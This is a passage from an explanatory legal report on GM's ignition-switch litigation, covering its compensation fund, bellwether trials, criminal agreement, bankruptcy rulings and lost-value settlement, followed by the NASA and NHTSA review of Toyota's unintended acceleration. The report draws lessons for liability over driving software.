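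CBS News reported that congressional staff and GM later found documents showing that the company had known of switch problems for a decade. In May 2014 the Meltons asked to cancel the settlement, and they sued again, alleging that GM had hidden evidence to induce them to settle. A settlement is normally final, even if the injured side later learns that its claim was worth more, but a court can cancel one obtained by fraud. In August 2014 the judge refused to dismiss the new suit (Crisco, 2015, *GM settles key Georgia wrongful death ignition switch suit*). The Meltons could then try to prove fraud, but they settled again in March 2015 on confidential terms.

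No court decided whether the switch killed Brooke Melton or whether GM defrauded her parents. The suit mattered because of the evidence it produced, including X-rays that showed the switch had changed. X-rays will not show what changed between two versions of driving software, so lawyers in a software case will depend even more on getting the manufacturer's records.

### The compensation fund

GM hired Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, to pay people the switch had hurt. Feinberg (2014) explained the rules to a Senate subcommittee that July. GM could not appeal his decisions, and it set no limit on total payments. The fund covered deaths and physical injuries but not the lost value of cars. Drivers, passengers, pedestrians and people in other vehicles could all apply, as could people who had settled with GM before they learned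 of the defect.

Some of these rules were more generous than a court would have been. Feinberg ignored drinking, speeding and phone use by the driver, any of which could reduce or eliminate an award under comparative fault rules. He also ignored GM's 2009 bankruptcy, which gave the company a defence to many lawsuits. But he rejected any claim if an airbag or a seat-belt pretensioner, which tightens the belt in a crash, had fired. Both need power, so he reasoned that the key must have been in Run.

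Feinberg paid at least $1 million for a death, plus $300,000 for a surviving spouse and for each dependent, and an amount for lost earnings. The family of a driver who left a spouse and two children would get $1.9 million before lost earnings. For less serious injuries, he based payment on the length of the hospital stay, from $20,000 for one night to $500,000 for 32 nights or more. He called this "rough justice", and it spared him from reviewing thousands of medical files.

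Applicants saw their offer before they gave up the right to sue. "If you want punitive damages, don't come to this fund," Feinberg said (Claims Journal, 2014). Families who took the money therefore gave up the remedy that depends most on what GM knew, a question Feinberg never had to decide.

The fund received 4,343 claims and accepted 399, or 9.2%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). The accepted claims covered 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and the average payment was about $1.5 million. Reuters reported that families accepted all 124 offers for deaths and that 16 of the 18 people with the most serious injuries accepted theirs. By July 2015 Feinberg had found 3,499 claims ineligible and another 453 deficient, according to Canadian Underwriter's *General Motors ignition switch deaths total 124 as compensation fund nears completion*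 (2015), and applicants could not appeal.

The 9% acceptance rate is poor evidence that the fund GM paid for was stingy. Feinberg had set out to notify the owners of all 2.6 million recalled cars, along with former owners, and applying took little effort, so he was bound to receive many weak claims. He also accepted claims for more than eight times as many deaths as GM had acknowledged.

### Why GM acknowledged only 15 deaths

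GM first linked 13 deaths to the switch and had raised the figure to 15 by September 2015. Its engineers counted a death only when they were certain of the cause, Feinberg told CNNMoney. They also considered only front-seat deaths in head-on crashes where the front airbag had failed to open, according to Fox 13 Seattle's *At least 19 deaths tied to flawed GM cars* (2014). The Center for Auto Safety pointed out to Feinberg that this excluded Natasha Weigel, who died in the back seat in the 2006 Wisconsin crash. The count probably excluded Brooke Melton too, since the Center described hers as a loss-of-control crash that had nothing to do with airbags.

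Feinberg asked whether the switch was a "substantially likely" cause, as Jacobson (2014) reported in *GM ignition switch death toll likely to climb above 19 people*. Photographs often persuaded him. Some showed that the impact had pushed the engine into the back seat, yet the airbag had not opened.

Feinberg's standard was looser than GM's but not obviously looser than a court's. He called it proximate cause, which an injured person must also prove in a lawsuit, and like a civil jury, he decided what was more likely than not. His process differed from a trial mainly in the evidence. He could rely on police reports, photographs and repair records, and no GM lawyer cross-examined anyone.

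| Deaths | Who counted | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | GM | Deaths its engineers were sure of, where the airbag did not open |
| 124 | Feinberg's fund | Deaths in which the switch was a substantially likely cause |
| 169 | Associated Press | Apparently the fund's 124 plus 45 deaths in lawsuits that GM settled |
| 303 | Center for Auto Safety | Front-seat deaths in Ions and Cobalts where the airbag did not open, excluding rear impacts |

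The Center's figure of 169 deaths, reported in CBS New York's *GM To Pay $900M To Settle Criminal Case Over Ignition Switches*, comes from federal crash data. It is best read as a list of crashes to investigate, because an airbag can fail to deploy for reasons unrelated to the switch. No court tested whether the switch caused the 45 extra deaths.

GM paid for 124 deaths but was still acknowledging only 15 when it settled the criminal case. Fortune's *Number of GM victims who can receive compensation rises to 19* (2014) had reported that the company would accept Feinberg's number as the death total. But in the Fox 13 Seattle report, a GM spokesman said the company accepted Feinberg's decisions "for the compensation program", a narrower promise that fits the outcome.

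### The test trials

Hundreds of people sued instead. When similar lawsuits are pending in federal courts around the country, a panel of judges can send them to one judge for the work before trial, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation. Each claim remains a separate lawsuit under its own state's law, unlike in a class action, where one judgment covers the whole class. The ignition-switch cases went to Jesse Furman, a federal judge in Manhattan. He scheduled bellwether trials, which are trials of a few test cases that help the two sides estimate what the rest are worth and settle them.

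Robert Scheuer, an Oklahoma postal worker, brought the first case to go to trial, which the plaintiffs' lawyers had chosen. He said the switch had kept the airbags in his 2003 Saturn Ion from inflating in a May 2014 crash. Six days after the trial opened in January 2016, GM told Furman it had evidence that Scheuer and his wife had misled the jury, including about the loss of their "dream house". Furman called the case an "outlier" from which the parties were unlikely to learn much about the others. Scheuer dropped his case on 22 January without payment and cannot sue again, according to Reuters' *A Bombshell Just Nixed the First GM Ignition Switch Trial* (2016).

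GM chose the next case. Dionne Spain and Lawrence Barthelemy blamed the switch for injuries they suffered when Spain's 2007 Saturn Sky crashed on an icy New Orleans bridge in January 2014. Furman's order of March 2016 in *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation* attaches the verdict form, which lists the jurors' answers:

- The car was unreasonably dangerous because it departed from GM's own specifications or from otherwise identical cars.
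- The plaintiffs had not proved that GM should have used an alternative design that could have prevented their injuries.
- GM had failed to use reasonable care to warn Spain of the danger.
- The defect had not caused either plaintiff's injuries.

The last answer meant that Spain and Barthelemy got nothing, and the jurors never reached the questions about Spain's driving. One juror, David Williams, said afterwards that the plaintiffs "never proved the car stalled", according to Reuters' *A U.S. Jury Just Handed GM a Major Win* (2016). GM argued that ice had caused more than 30 other accidents in the area that night.

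The first answer amounts to a finding of a manufacturing defect, which suggests that a jury may accept the same argument about driving software that doesn't meet its maker's written requirements when it ships. The answer on design is harder to interpret. The question was whether another design could have prevented these particular injuries, so jurors who blamed the ice had to answer no, whatever they thought of the longer plunger.

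Zachary Stevens sued GM in a Texas state court over a 2011 crash in which his 2007 Saturn Sky hit another vehicle and killed its driver. Prosecutors had charged him with manslaughter but dropped the case after the recall, according to his lawsuit. In August 2016 the civil jury took less than an hour to reject his claim, Reuters reported in *GM Cleared in Second Verdict Over Crash Blamed on Ignition Switch* (2016). The verdict is compatible with the dropped charge because prosecutors would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Stevens was to blame, while Stevens had to prove that the switch was probably to blame.

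Dennis Ward's trial in July 2017 concerned a later version of the switch, the 190. Ward hurt his knee when his 2009 Chevrolet HHR hit the car in front in Tucson. GM conceded that the earlier 423 switch was defective but argued that a stronger spring had fixed the fault in the 190. The jury agreed that Ward's switch was not defective (Bellon, 2017, *Jury Clears GM of Liability in First Trial Over Updated Ignition Switch*). About 230 other claims over the 190 switch were pending. GM had recalled 2008–2011 HHRs because a mechanic might have installed an old switch during a repair, so the recall was weak evidence that any particular car had a defective switch.

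By then GM had lost none of the seven cases that went to trial, according to Courthouse News' *Jury Clears GM in Arizona Ignition-Switch Suit*, although the article describes only five of them, including Scheuer's. GM had also settled three other test cases before trial. Furman dismissed the last remaining federal case in December 2022. No plaintiff seems to have won a verdict against GM over the switch, though state trials are harder to trace.

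The strongest claims mostly never reached a jury, so this record does not show that the claims were generally weak. Feinberg's fund had already paid the families of 124 people. In September 2015 GM also settled with 1,385 people who had stayed out of the fund, using part of a $575 million payment that also covered a shareholder suit. The two federal cases that reached a verdict involved a pileup on an icy bridge and a rear-end collision with a knee injury.

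### Why an admitted defect was not enough

GM's concession about the 423 switch established that the part was defective, not that it had caused any particular crash. A weak switch makes it easier for the key to slip, but most trips in the recalled cars ended without incident, and the cars also crashed for reasons unrelated to the switch. Each claimant therefore had to show that the key had moved in their crash and that this had made a difference. The malfunction doctrine would have been little help to Spain, because the evidence suggested that the ice had caused the crash.

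An airbag that stayed shut in a hard frontal crash was a useful clue that the ignition switch was at fault. GM's data included 22 such failures with a recorded key position, and the key was out of Run in 14 of them (64%). If that rate held generally, a claimant whose airbag did not open could argue that the switch was more likely than not the reason. Feinberg drew roughly this inference from his photographs. But 22 crashes are a small sample, and courts usually want evidence about the crash in front of them. The inference also doesn't work for minor collisions, in which airbags are not supposed to open.

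About 213 plaintiffs had the opposite problem, because their airbags had opened. The airbag system needs power for at least 2.5 seconds before impact, so the key must have been in Run by then. These plaintiffs argued that the key had slipped out of Run, made them lose control, and then slipped back in time for the airbags to work. The two sides picked two cases to test this theory. Vivian Garza had hit a stopped car on an icy Texas bridge, and Ruby Greenroad, aged 89, had gone off an overpass in her Cobalt.

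Garza's evidence included data from her car's recorder, which showed the engine speed falling to zero shortly before the crash. GM's engineers had also once suggested a double movement of the key to explain three other accidents. But the recordings from those accidents did not show the same drop in engine speed, and the plaintiffs' experts had no confirmed example of a double movement on the road and no experiment that reproduced one. Furman excluded the experts' theory as speculation in his December 2017 opinion in *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation*, and GM won both cases without a trial.

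The last federal case, *Robinson v. General Motors, LLC*, failed because the plaintiff had no expert. Cleon Davis died in 2011 when a 2008 Chevrolet Impala hit a barrier on a Virginia highway and its airbags did not open. The driver had been speeding and drinking. Davis's sister, Norma Robinson, who no longer had a lawyer, submitted a GM recall notice as her expert evidence. Furman ruled that she needed an expert to show that the key had turned in this crash and that its turning had caused her brother's death. She could not rely on strict liability instead, because Virginia does not allow it in product cases.

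An automated car records far more than a 2005 Cobalt did, so it should be easier to find out whether a known software fault was active in a given crash. But the injured person still has to obtain the recording and hire an expert to interpret it, and a claim over a broken bone may not be worth that expense.

### The penalty for late reporting

In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), signed that May, GM admitted that it had failed to report the ignition-switch defect within five working days and agreed to pay $35 million, the most the law allowed for a related series of violations. The government did not have to prove that the switch had caused any crash. The statute set a fine of up to $7,000 per violation and counted each car separately, so without the cap, the maximum fine for the 2,190,934 cars recalled in the United States would have been about $15.3 billion.

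The fine comes to about $16 a car, less than a third of the $53 that GM had expected to spend on each car in the first recall. A penalty that small gives a company little reason to report early. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2014) asked Congress to raise the cap to $300 million, and Congress raised it to $105 million the following year. NHTSA needed makers to be candid. In 2007 and 2010 it had reviewed data on Cobalt airbags and decided that it did not have enough to open an investigation.

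The order's conditions may have mattered more than the fine. One condition bars GM from postponing a recall meeting because it has not yet found the precise cause of a defect or a remedy, which is how it lost much of the time between 2012 and 2014. This condition outlasts the order's three-year term, but it binds only GM. A similar rule for every manufacturer would be useful for driving software, since engineers can often see that a system keeps making an error long before they can explain it.

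NHTSA also attached a 2008 GM training presentation that told employees to replace "problem" with "issue" and "defect" with "does not perform to design", and to avoid words such as "deathtrap". The order required GM to disavow this kind of advice in its training. GM's lawyers had reason to worry about how jurors would read the company's emails, as Ford's experience with the Pinto showed, but managers have more trouble finding out that a fault is dangerous if engineers can't say so.

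### The deferred prosecution agreement

In September 2015 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged GM with wire fraud and with scheming to conceal a safety defect from NHTSA. The fraud charge concerned certified used cars with the defective switch, which GM dealers sold in 2012 and 2013, when GM no longer sold new cars with the switch. GM assured buyers that the ignition systems and keys met all safety standards, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*.

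Prosecutors filed the charges together with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they would drop the case after three years if GM kept its promises. GM admitted the facts, forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor, Bart Schwartz. He reviewed how GM corrected earlier safety assurances and followed its own recall procedures, as the U.S. Attorney's Office explains in *United States v. General Motors Company*. He also examined how GM handled defects in certified used cars and whether the lawyers and engineers working on injury claims shared what they learned with the people who decided on recalls, which the Melton case had shown they failed to do.

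A judge dismissed the charges in September 2018 after prosecutors reported that GM had complied with its agreement (Shepardson, 2018, *Government Ends Criminal Case Over GM Handling of Ignition Switch Defect*). GM had fired 15 employees, but prosecutors charged no individual, although the agreement protected only the company and its subsidiaries. Laura Christian, whose daughter died in a Cobalt, called the penalty a "slap on the wrist". Preet Bharara, the U.S. attorney, told disappointed families that his office applied the laws "as we find them". Federal law made it a crime to deceive the regulator, but selling a car with a deadly defect was not in itself a crime. To convict an individual of deception, prosecutors would also have had to prove what that person knew and intended, and knowledge of the switch was scattered across GM's departments.

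Both government cases enforced the duty to report a defect, which is separate from the duty to sell a safe car. GM broke the reporting duty between 2012 and 2014, and would have done so even if nobody had been hurt in those months. The duty to sell a safe car applied when each car left the factory, and a person can recover damages for a breach only if it injured them. The criminal charges therefore did not cover the approval of the switch in 2002 or the repairs that GM rejected in 2005, the decisions that matter most in a design-defect claim. The two duties come closest in the tort duty to warn after sale, and the jurors in Spain's case could consider what GM had learned after her car was built. A company may still owe damages for crashes caused by a software fault it reported on time, and may face a penalty for hiding crash data even if its software was sound.

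### Why these outcomes do not bind later courts

A settlement is a contract between the parties and resolves no point of law. The Meltons' second settlement is confidential, so later lawyers cannot use its amount as a guide. GM's $120 million settlement with 49 states in October 2017 also resolved no point of law, though its amount is public. The consent order with NHTSA expressly gives no rights to anyone who is not a party to it.

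The U.S. Department of Justice's prosecution agreement with GM is somewhat more useful to claimants because it contains detailed admissions. It bars GM from contradicting those facts in any lawsuit but allows any defence consistent with them. GM could thus admit that it concealed the defect and still argue that ice caused a particular crash. The agreement also states that GM does not accept responsibility for what the old General Motors did before the July 2009 bankruptcy sale. The judge who dismissed the charges did not have to decide whether the admitted facts proved a crime.

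Jury verdicts create no precedent either, because jurors decide the facts of one case. Carl Tobias, a law professor, told Reuters that the jury's finding that Spain's Saturn Sky was dangerous seemed "pretty important in the long run". A claimant can sometimes stop a company from disputing again an issue that it lost in an earlier case, but generally only if the earlier judgment depended on that issue. GM won Spain's case, so the judgment did not depend on the finding about her car.

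Other judges may find Furman's written rulings of law persuasive, particularly on the need for expert proof, but a federal trial judge's rulings do not bind other courts. An appeals court could have made binding law, but such cases seldom get that far. SDNY Blog reported Furman's observation that the pressure to settle in multidistrict litigation keeps many questions from reaching an ordinary appeal.

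## The GM bankruptcy and the claims for lost car value

Despite the pressure to settle, litigation over GM's 2009 bankruptcy reached the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, whose published rulings bind the lower federal courts in those states. Furman also wrote long, non-binding opinions on claims by uninjured owners for the lost value of their cars.

### A sale "free and clear"

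General Motors Corporation lost more than $70 billion in a year and a half and filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009. It used section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code to sell almost all of its business to a new company, mostly owned by the US Treasury. The sale closed on 10 July, whereas an ordinary reorganisation, in which creditors vote on a plan, can take years. The buyer is today's General Motors LLC, or new GM. The seller, old GM, kept most of the debts and renamed itself Motors Liquidation Company, and a trust later took over paying its creditors.

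A company that buys another's assets does not normally take on the seller's debts. Successor liability is the exception, and under many states' laws it lets an injured person sue the buyer if, for example, the buyer simply carries on the old business. New GM did carry on the old business, so the sale order transferred it "free and clear" of successor claims. The bankruptcy judge, Robert Gerber, approved the sale after hearing more than 850 objections, some from crash victims and state attorneys general.

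New GM did accept fifteen categories of liability, including repairs under written warranties and injuries in crashes after the closing date, even in cars that old GM had built. It also accepted claims under state "lemon laws", which protect buyers whose cars the maker repeatedly fails to fix. Old GM kept the rest, including injuries from earlier crashes and claims for lost value. When owners sued over the ignition switch in 2014, new GM asked the bankruptcy court to enforce the order. By then the trust had distributed about 90% of the new GM securities it held for creditors, so owners who could not sue new GM had little left to claim.

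### Why the order did not stop the ignition-switch claims

In April 2015 Gerber ruled mostly for new GM. He found that old GM should have told owners about the sale by mail, but thought their objections would have changed nothing. The Second Circuit reversed most of his decision in 2016, in *In re Motors Liquidation Co*, also known as *Elliott v. General Motors* after one of the plaintiffs.

The judges first considered which claims a "free and clear" order can cover. The claim must arise from the old company's conduct before the bankruptcy, and the claimant must have had enough contact with the company to be identifiable. In an example they borrowed from an earlier case, a bankrupt builder of 10,000 bridges can predict that one will collapse but cannot know who will be on it. People who owned old GM cars in 2009, or had already been injured by them, were identifiable. The order did not cover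 the claims of people who bought the cars used after the sale, because those buyers were not identifiable. It also did not cover claims about new GM's own conduct, such as false assurances of safety.

The next issue was whether the owners had received adequate notice. Constitutional due process prevents a court from extinguishing people's claims without giving them a fair chance to object. A bankrupt company must write directly to people whose claims it knows of or could discover with reasonable diligence, while a newspaper notice is enough for everyone else. Owners of cars with the defective switch got only the newspaper notice. Old GM could have written to many of them, because federal law requires carmakers to keep the name and address of each car's first buyer.

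The judges accepted Gerber's finding that old GM knew or should have known of the defect. They cited the failed tests, the complaints about stalling, the Wisconsin police report, and the fact that by May 2009, a few weeks before the bankruptcy, GM staff considered the ignition switch one of the two most likely explanations for the loss of power before the airbag failures. Even if nobody had connected the evidence, the judges thought a diligent company would have. In their view, old GM knew that certain models were stalling and that airbags were not opening, and it should have disclosed that much even without knowing the root cause.

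New GM replied that the owners were unknown creditors because their claims were still contingent. The judges answered that the claims were contingent only on old GM telling people about the defect, and they refused to reward a company for keeping quiet.

The last question was whether a letter would have made any difference. The judges did not decide whether the owners had to prove this, but held that they had. State attorneys general had persuaded new GM to accept lemon-law claims in 2009 through bargaining rather than legal argument. The ignition-switch owners might have done the same, since GM badly needed customers' confidence and each day of delay would have cost it more than $125 million. This is the least secure part of the ruling because it relies on a guess about negotiations that never took place, although the court had to guess only because old GM had said nothing.

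The ruling removed new GM's legal protection but did not make the company liable, because owners still had to prove successor liability under state law. The appeal judges sent claims about other defects back to the bankruptcy court, because nobody had yet established what old GM knew about them. In July 2017 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York limited the benefit of the ruling to people whose own cars had the defective switch. It also held that the sale order bound used-car buyers as much as the previous owners, which is hard to reconcile with what the appeal judges had said about those buyers.

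### Punitive damages for the old company's conduct

New GM had agreed to pay for injuries in later crashes, and some of the injured argued that this included punitive damages for old GM's conduct. Writing for the Second Circuit in *In re Motors Liquidation Co*, Jacobs (2019) rejected the argument. New GM had accepted liabilities "for" death and injury that arose directly from the death or injury, and punitive damages fell outside the agreement because they do not compensate for an injury. Jacobs also held that the sale order barred plaintiffs from seeking punitive damages through successor liability. The bar applied even though these plaintiffs had had no contact with old GM before the sale, because any conduct worth punishing had ended by the time of the sale.

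Before the bankruptcy sale, GM approved the switch, rejected the repairs and kept the old part number, so plaintiffs cannot collect punitive damages from new GM for those decisions. They could seek such damages only for new GM's own conduct, such as its delay in reporting the defect after 2012.

| Claim against new GM | Position after the two Second Circuit rulings |
|---|---|
| Compensation for a crash after the sale | New GM accepted these claims in 2009 |
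| Punitive damages for old GM's conduct | The sale order bars them |
| Compensation for a crash before the sale, caused by the switch | Allowed to proceed, because old GM did not notify owners directly |
| Lost value of a car with the switch, owned before the sale | Allowed to proceed for the same reason |
| Lost value of a used car bought after the sale | Outside the order, though the bankruptcy court later disagreed |
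| New GM's own conduct after the sale | Outside the order |

### Whether records would defeat another company's shield

Suppose a driverless-car company goes bankrupt and sells its software and fleet free and clear. If its incident reports showed a dangerous fault it had not disclosed, *Elliott* would be a strong precedent against the buyer. A known pattern of failures would be enough, even if the company had not diagnosed the fault. The company would also struggle to argue that it could not reach its customers, because it would have their contact details.

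But if the company emailed every customer about the fault and the sale, the order would probably bar the claims of anyone who did not respond. Internal records would therefore help customers get around the order only if the company had concealed what was in them.

The Second Circuit also called the facts of the GM sale "peculiar". The government owned most of the buyer and wanted to reassure car owners, which gave people with claims unusual bargaining power. Customers of a failed start-up might have none, so a judge could decide that a letter about the sale would not have helped them.

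A pedestrian hit by one of the cars after the sale would have had no earlier contact with the bankrupt company, so under *Elliott* the sale order could not bar her claim for compensation. But she would still need a basis in state law for holding the buyer liable, unless the buyer had agreed to cover later crashes, as new GM did.

### Owners who were never hurt

Economic loss is loss of money or of the car's value, with no injury. Few people crashed because of the switch, but every owner could argue that the car had been worth less than its price. In 2017 a lawyer for the owners told Insurance Journal that there were about 11.9 million such claims, against 400 to 500 for injury or death. (The claims had by then spread to other GM recalls.)

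One of the two theories the owners' lawyers argued was brand devaluation, the claim that the scandal had damaged GM's reputation and so lowered the resale value of every GM car. In 2016 Furman rejected this theory outright, which would have allowed claims by owners whose own cars had no defect.

Furman accepted the other theory, benefit of the bargain, in principle. Under it, a buyer who pays for a safe car and gets a defective one can claim the difference in value between the car promised and the car delivered. In August 2019 he ruled on damages under the laws of California, Missouri and Texas, which he and the parties had chosen as test states. Under that ruling, a buyer can recover the cost of repairing the car or the difference between its market value as promised and as sold, whichever is less.

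### The survey of car buyers

To prove the gap in market value, the owners relied on Stefan Boedeker, an expert who used a survey method called conjoint analysis. He showed people cars with different features, defects and prices and asked which they would buy. From their answers he estimated how much less buyers would have paid if GM had disclosed each defect. He then assumed that GM would have sold just as many cars at the lower price.

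Furman rejected this evidence because a market price depends on what sellers will accept as well as on what buyers will pay. He gave the example of a $100 widget with a defect that costs $5 to fix. If customers who knew of the defect would pay only $75, the maker would repair the widget and sell it for $100, keeping $95 after the repair, rather than sell it unrepaired for $75. The survey also produced some odd results. For example, Boedeker's model put one owner's loss at up to $4,714, although the owner, Deloris Hamilton, had paid $3,500 for her car.

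The owners objected that this reasoning would leave buyers with no damages in some cases where a company knowingly sold a dangerous product. The objection has some merit. Companies don't openly sell cars with lethal defects, so nobody can look up the market price of one. The more dangerous the defect, the harder it is to prove how much it reduced the car's value. Furman answered in December 2019 that state law compensates buyers for lost market value and sometimes adds punitive damages to deter deliberate wrongdoing. But GM had offered free repairs, and three weeks earlier the Second Circuit had barred crash victims from seeking punitive damages for old GM's conduct.

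Other judges have been more lenient. In a case about MyFord Touch, Ford's touchscreen system, a California federal judge accepted a Boedeker survey that made a similar assumption about supply. Furman refused to change his ruling but called the question close and let the owners seek an immediate appeal. The parties settled about three months later, so his ruling remains one trial judge's reading of three states' laws.

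### What a free repair does to damages

These damages cannot exceed the cost of repair, and an owner who gets a free repair pays nothing. Furman therefore held that GM's recalls could reduce the owners' damages to zero, even though courts measure these damages as of the time of sale. He compared the owners to a customer who buys a pack of raffle tickets and finds one missing. Once the shop gives her the missing ticket, it owes her nothing more. He did not decide whether GM's repairs had actually worked.

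Some of the cases he relied on concerned software. In 2013 a federal judge in California dismissed a claim over the anti-lock brakes in Toyota hybrids because a software update had given the owners the safe brakes they had paid for, and an appeals court affirmed. Another California case, over Hewlett-Packard software, ended the same way after an upgrade.

A free over-the-air update that fully corrects an ordinary bug would therefore probably defeat most claims for the lost value of an automated car, at least before judges who follow Furman. Texas owners face a further obstacle, because they cannot recover unless the defect has shown itself in their own car.

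The argument is weaker when the update makes the car safe by limiting what it can do. If a company sells a car that can steer itself on city streets and then limits the feature to motorways, the danger may be gone, but the buyer still doesn't have the car she paid for. A software update also doesn't help a company much if its customers say that the promised feature never worked, as Tesla buyers allege in a class action. Furman also left open the claims of owners who had sold their cars before the recall and of those who wanted payment for time lost to repairs.

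Furman's approach gives companies little reason to repair defects quickly. The California owners argued that they had driven a more dangerous car in the years before the recall. Furman replied that they had not cited any case that awarded damages for a risk of injury when no injury occurred. On that reasoning, a repair after ten years reduces the damages for lost value as much as one after ten days. Any penalty for the delay has to come from regulators, prosecutors or people who were hurt in the meantime.

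### The settlement

In March 2020 the owners accepted $120 million, separate from the $120 million that GM had paid to the states in 2017. GM contributed up to $70 million, according to Insurance Journal, and the old company's trust up to $50 million, according to Lieff Cabraser, one of the owners' law firms. *GM Strikes $120M Deal With Drivers In Ignition Switch MDL* (Field, 2020) reported up to $34.5 million more for the lawyers.

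Furman approved the deal that December. It resolved about 100 class actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Greenlighted for $120 Million Defective Ignition Switch Deal* (2020). The Southern District of New York's *Final Order and Final Judgment Granting Final Approval* (2020) lists seven recalls the settlement covers, including some for side airbags and power steering, and states that GM admitted no wrongdoing.

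The owners originally claimed more than $77 billion, according to Cornerstone Research's *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation*. They settled for about 0.16% of that, or between 1% and 2% of the $7 to $10 billion estimate that the Second Circuit had cited for the lost-value claims GM wanted to block. The settlement comes to about $10 for each of the 11.9 million claims.

Furman's ruling on the survey had removed the owners' only evidence of lost market value in the test states, which helps to explain the low figure. The owners' losses may also have been small. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that worked for GM's lawyers, reported that its experts found no significant change in GM's sales after the recalls and no general fall in the price of the recalled cars. Furman did not rule on these findings.

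The owners' lawyers had hoped for far more in 2017, when they negotiated a deal in which the trust would accept $10 billion of their claims. That would have pushed the total claims against old GM above $35 billion, the level at which new GM had promised to give the trust about $1 billion more in stock. GM called the plan a "contrived scheme" and vowed to fight it in court.

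## Toyota unintended acceleration: proving a defect in software

GM conceded that its original ignition switch was defective, and the defect could be measured with a torque gauge. The plaintiffs who sued Toyota alleged that its cars had sped up by themselves, and they had to prove that a defect existed at all. They suspected the engine-control software, and a software failure that lasts a few seconds leaves no broken part to examine.

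### How an electronic throttle works

The throttle is a valve that lets air into the engine, and the wider it opens, the more power the engine produces. In older cars, a cable connected the valve to the accelerator pedal. With the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the cable with electronic throttle control. Two sensors measure how far the driver has pressed the pedal and send their readings to a computer. Software there calculates how far the valve should open, and a small motor moves it.

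NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes the safeguards. If one pedal sensor fails, the software goes into a "limp home" mode that limits the throttle to about 15 degrees beyond idle. If either sensor indicates that the driver has released the pedal, the software cuts the fuel to keep the engine below 2,500 revolutions per minute. A second chip monitors the main processor.

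### What NASA tested and what it could not rule out

In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States for two mechanical faults, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, and some pedals could stick. Members of Congress asked whether electronics were also to blame, and in March 2010 NHTSA brought in engineers from NASA.

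NASA concentrated on the 2005 Camry. Its engineers searched more than 280,000 lines of code with automated tools, modelled the throttle software mathematically and introduced electrical faults on test benches. They also exposed six cars, bought from owners who had complained, to electromagnetic radiation well above certification levels. The radiation sometimes slowed or stalled the engine but never made a car accelerate.

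NASA's engineers found two ways the electronics could in theory open the throttle wide without leaving a fault code, the record a car stores when it detects a problem. The first was a pair of electrical faults in the pedal sensors that together imitated a real press of the pedal. In a pedal from one complaint, NASA found a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that had grown between two contacts and caused a short circuit. The short could have caused a large throttle opening only if a second fault of exactly the right resistance had occurred at the right moment. The second way was a malfunction of the main processor's software that the monitor chip failed to notice. NASA searched the code for such a malfunction and found none.

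NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) gives a good reason to doubt the sensor theory. Only a narrow range of paired electrical faults escapes detection, so if such faults were common, most would trigger fault codes, and Toyota's warranty records would contain many of them. The records showed no such trend. But this argument doesn't work for the software theory, because the program that stops running may be the one that records the codes.

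NASA also found that complaints had not risen when Toyota introduced electronic throttles, although they rose sharply with publicity. That counts against a common electronic defect, but a rare one could go unnoticed in the data. NASA put reports of unintended acceleration at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year, or one in 1.4 billion miles, including cases caused by drivers' mistakes. At that rate, an engineer would have to run 100,000 ordinary cars for about a year to expect to see one event.

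NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but warned that its failure to find proof "does not mean it could not occur". Transportation secretary Ray LaHood was less careful, announcing that there was no electronic cause of high-speed acceleration in Toyotas and adding "Period", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

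Toyota also overstated its case when it wrote in *'Tin Whiskers' and Other Discredited Unintended Acceleration Theories* that nobody had found a real example of tin whiskers causing unintended acceleration. NHTSA knew of four incidents that appeared to involve a short circuit caused by tin whiskers, which could make the throttle jump by up to 15 degrees. Releasing the pedal ended the acceleration, and nobody was hurt, but NHTSA described Toyota's protection against this fault as "an imperfect fail-safe strategy".

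### The wrong pedal

NHTSA thought that most of the complaints came from drivers who had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. These incidents typically began when the car was stationary or moving slowly, and the driver reported that the brakes did not work. A throttle fault cannot disable the brakes, and NASA found no electrical path by which it might. NHTSA's tests showed that a Camry's brakes could overcome the engine, although a driver who pumps the brake pedal with the throttle wide open can lose power assistance.

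In 2010 the agency also inspected cars from alleged incidents and read their event data recorders, which save a few seconds of data around a crash. In every case but one, where something had trapped the pedal, the driver had been pressing the accelerator and had braked only in the last second or so, if at all.

This is strong evidence about the typical complaint, but NHTSA thought floor mats rather than pedal errors most likely caused the few long, high-speed incidents. NASA noted that the 2005 Camry's recorder stored nothing from before a crash, and that no tool could recover what the software had been doing. Both lawsuits that tested the software theory concerned 2005 Camrys, which the mechanical recalls did not cover.

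NHTSA's investigators were blaming drivers in unexplained cases long before electronic throttles. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* described how investigators of the Audi 5000 in the 1980s could think of no combination of failures that would disable the brakes and open the throttle without leaving physical evidence, and so concluded that drivers had used the wrong pedal. That reasoning made sense for cables and valves but is less convincing for software, which can fail and then work normally after a restart. Dell'Osso (2014), a plaintiffs' lawyer, correctly pointed out in *Safety concerns with the 21st century car* that a computer records a fault code only for failures its programmers anticipated, and may miss a fault that comes and goes between two of its self-checks.

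### Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007 Jean Bookout, aged 76, was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in her 2005 Camry when, by her account, the throttle stopped responding and the brakes did not stop the car. She applied the parking brake, and the rear tyres left skid marks of 150 and 25 feet, but the car crossed the road at the bottom of the ramp and hit an embankment. Her friend Barbara Schwarz died, and Bookout spent five months recovering, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy highly critical of both Toyota and NHTSA.

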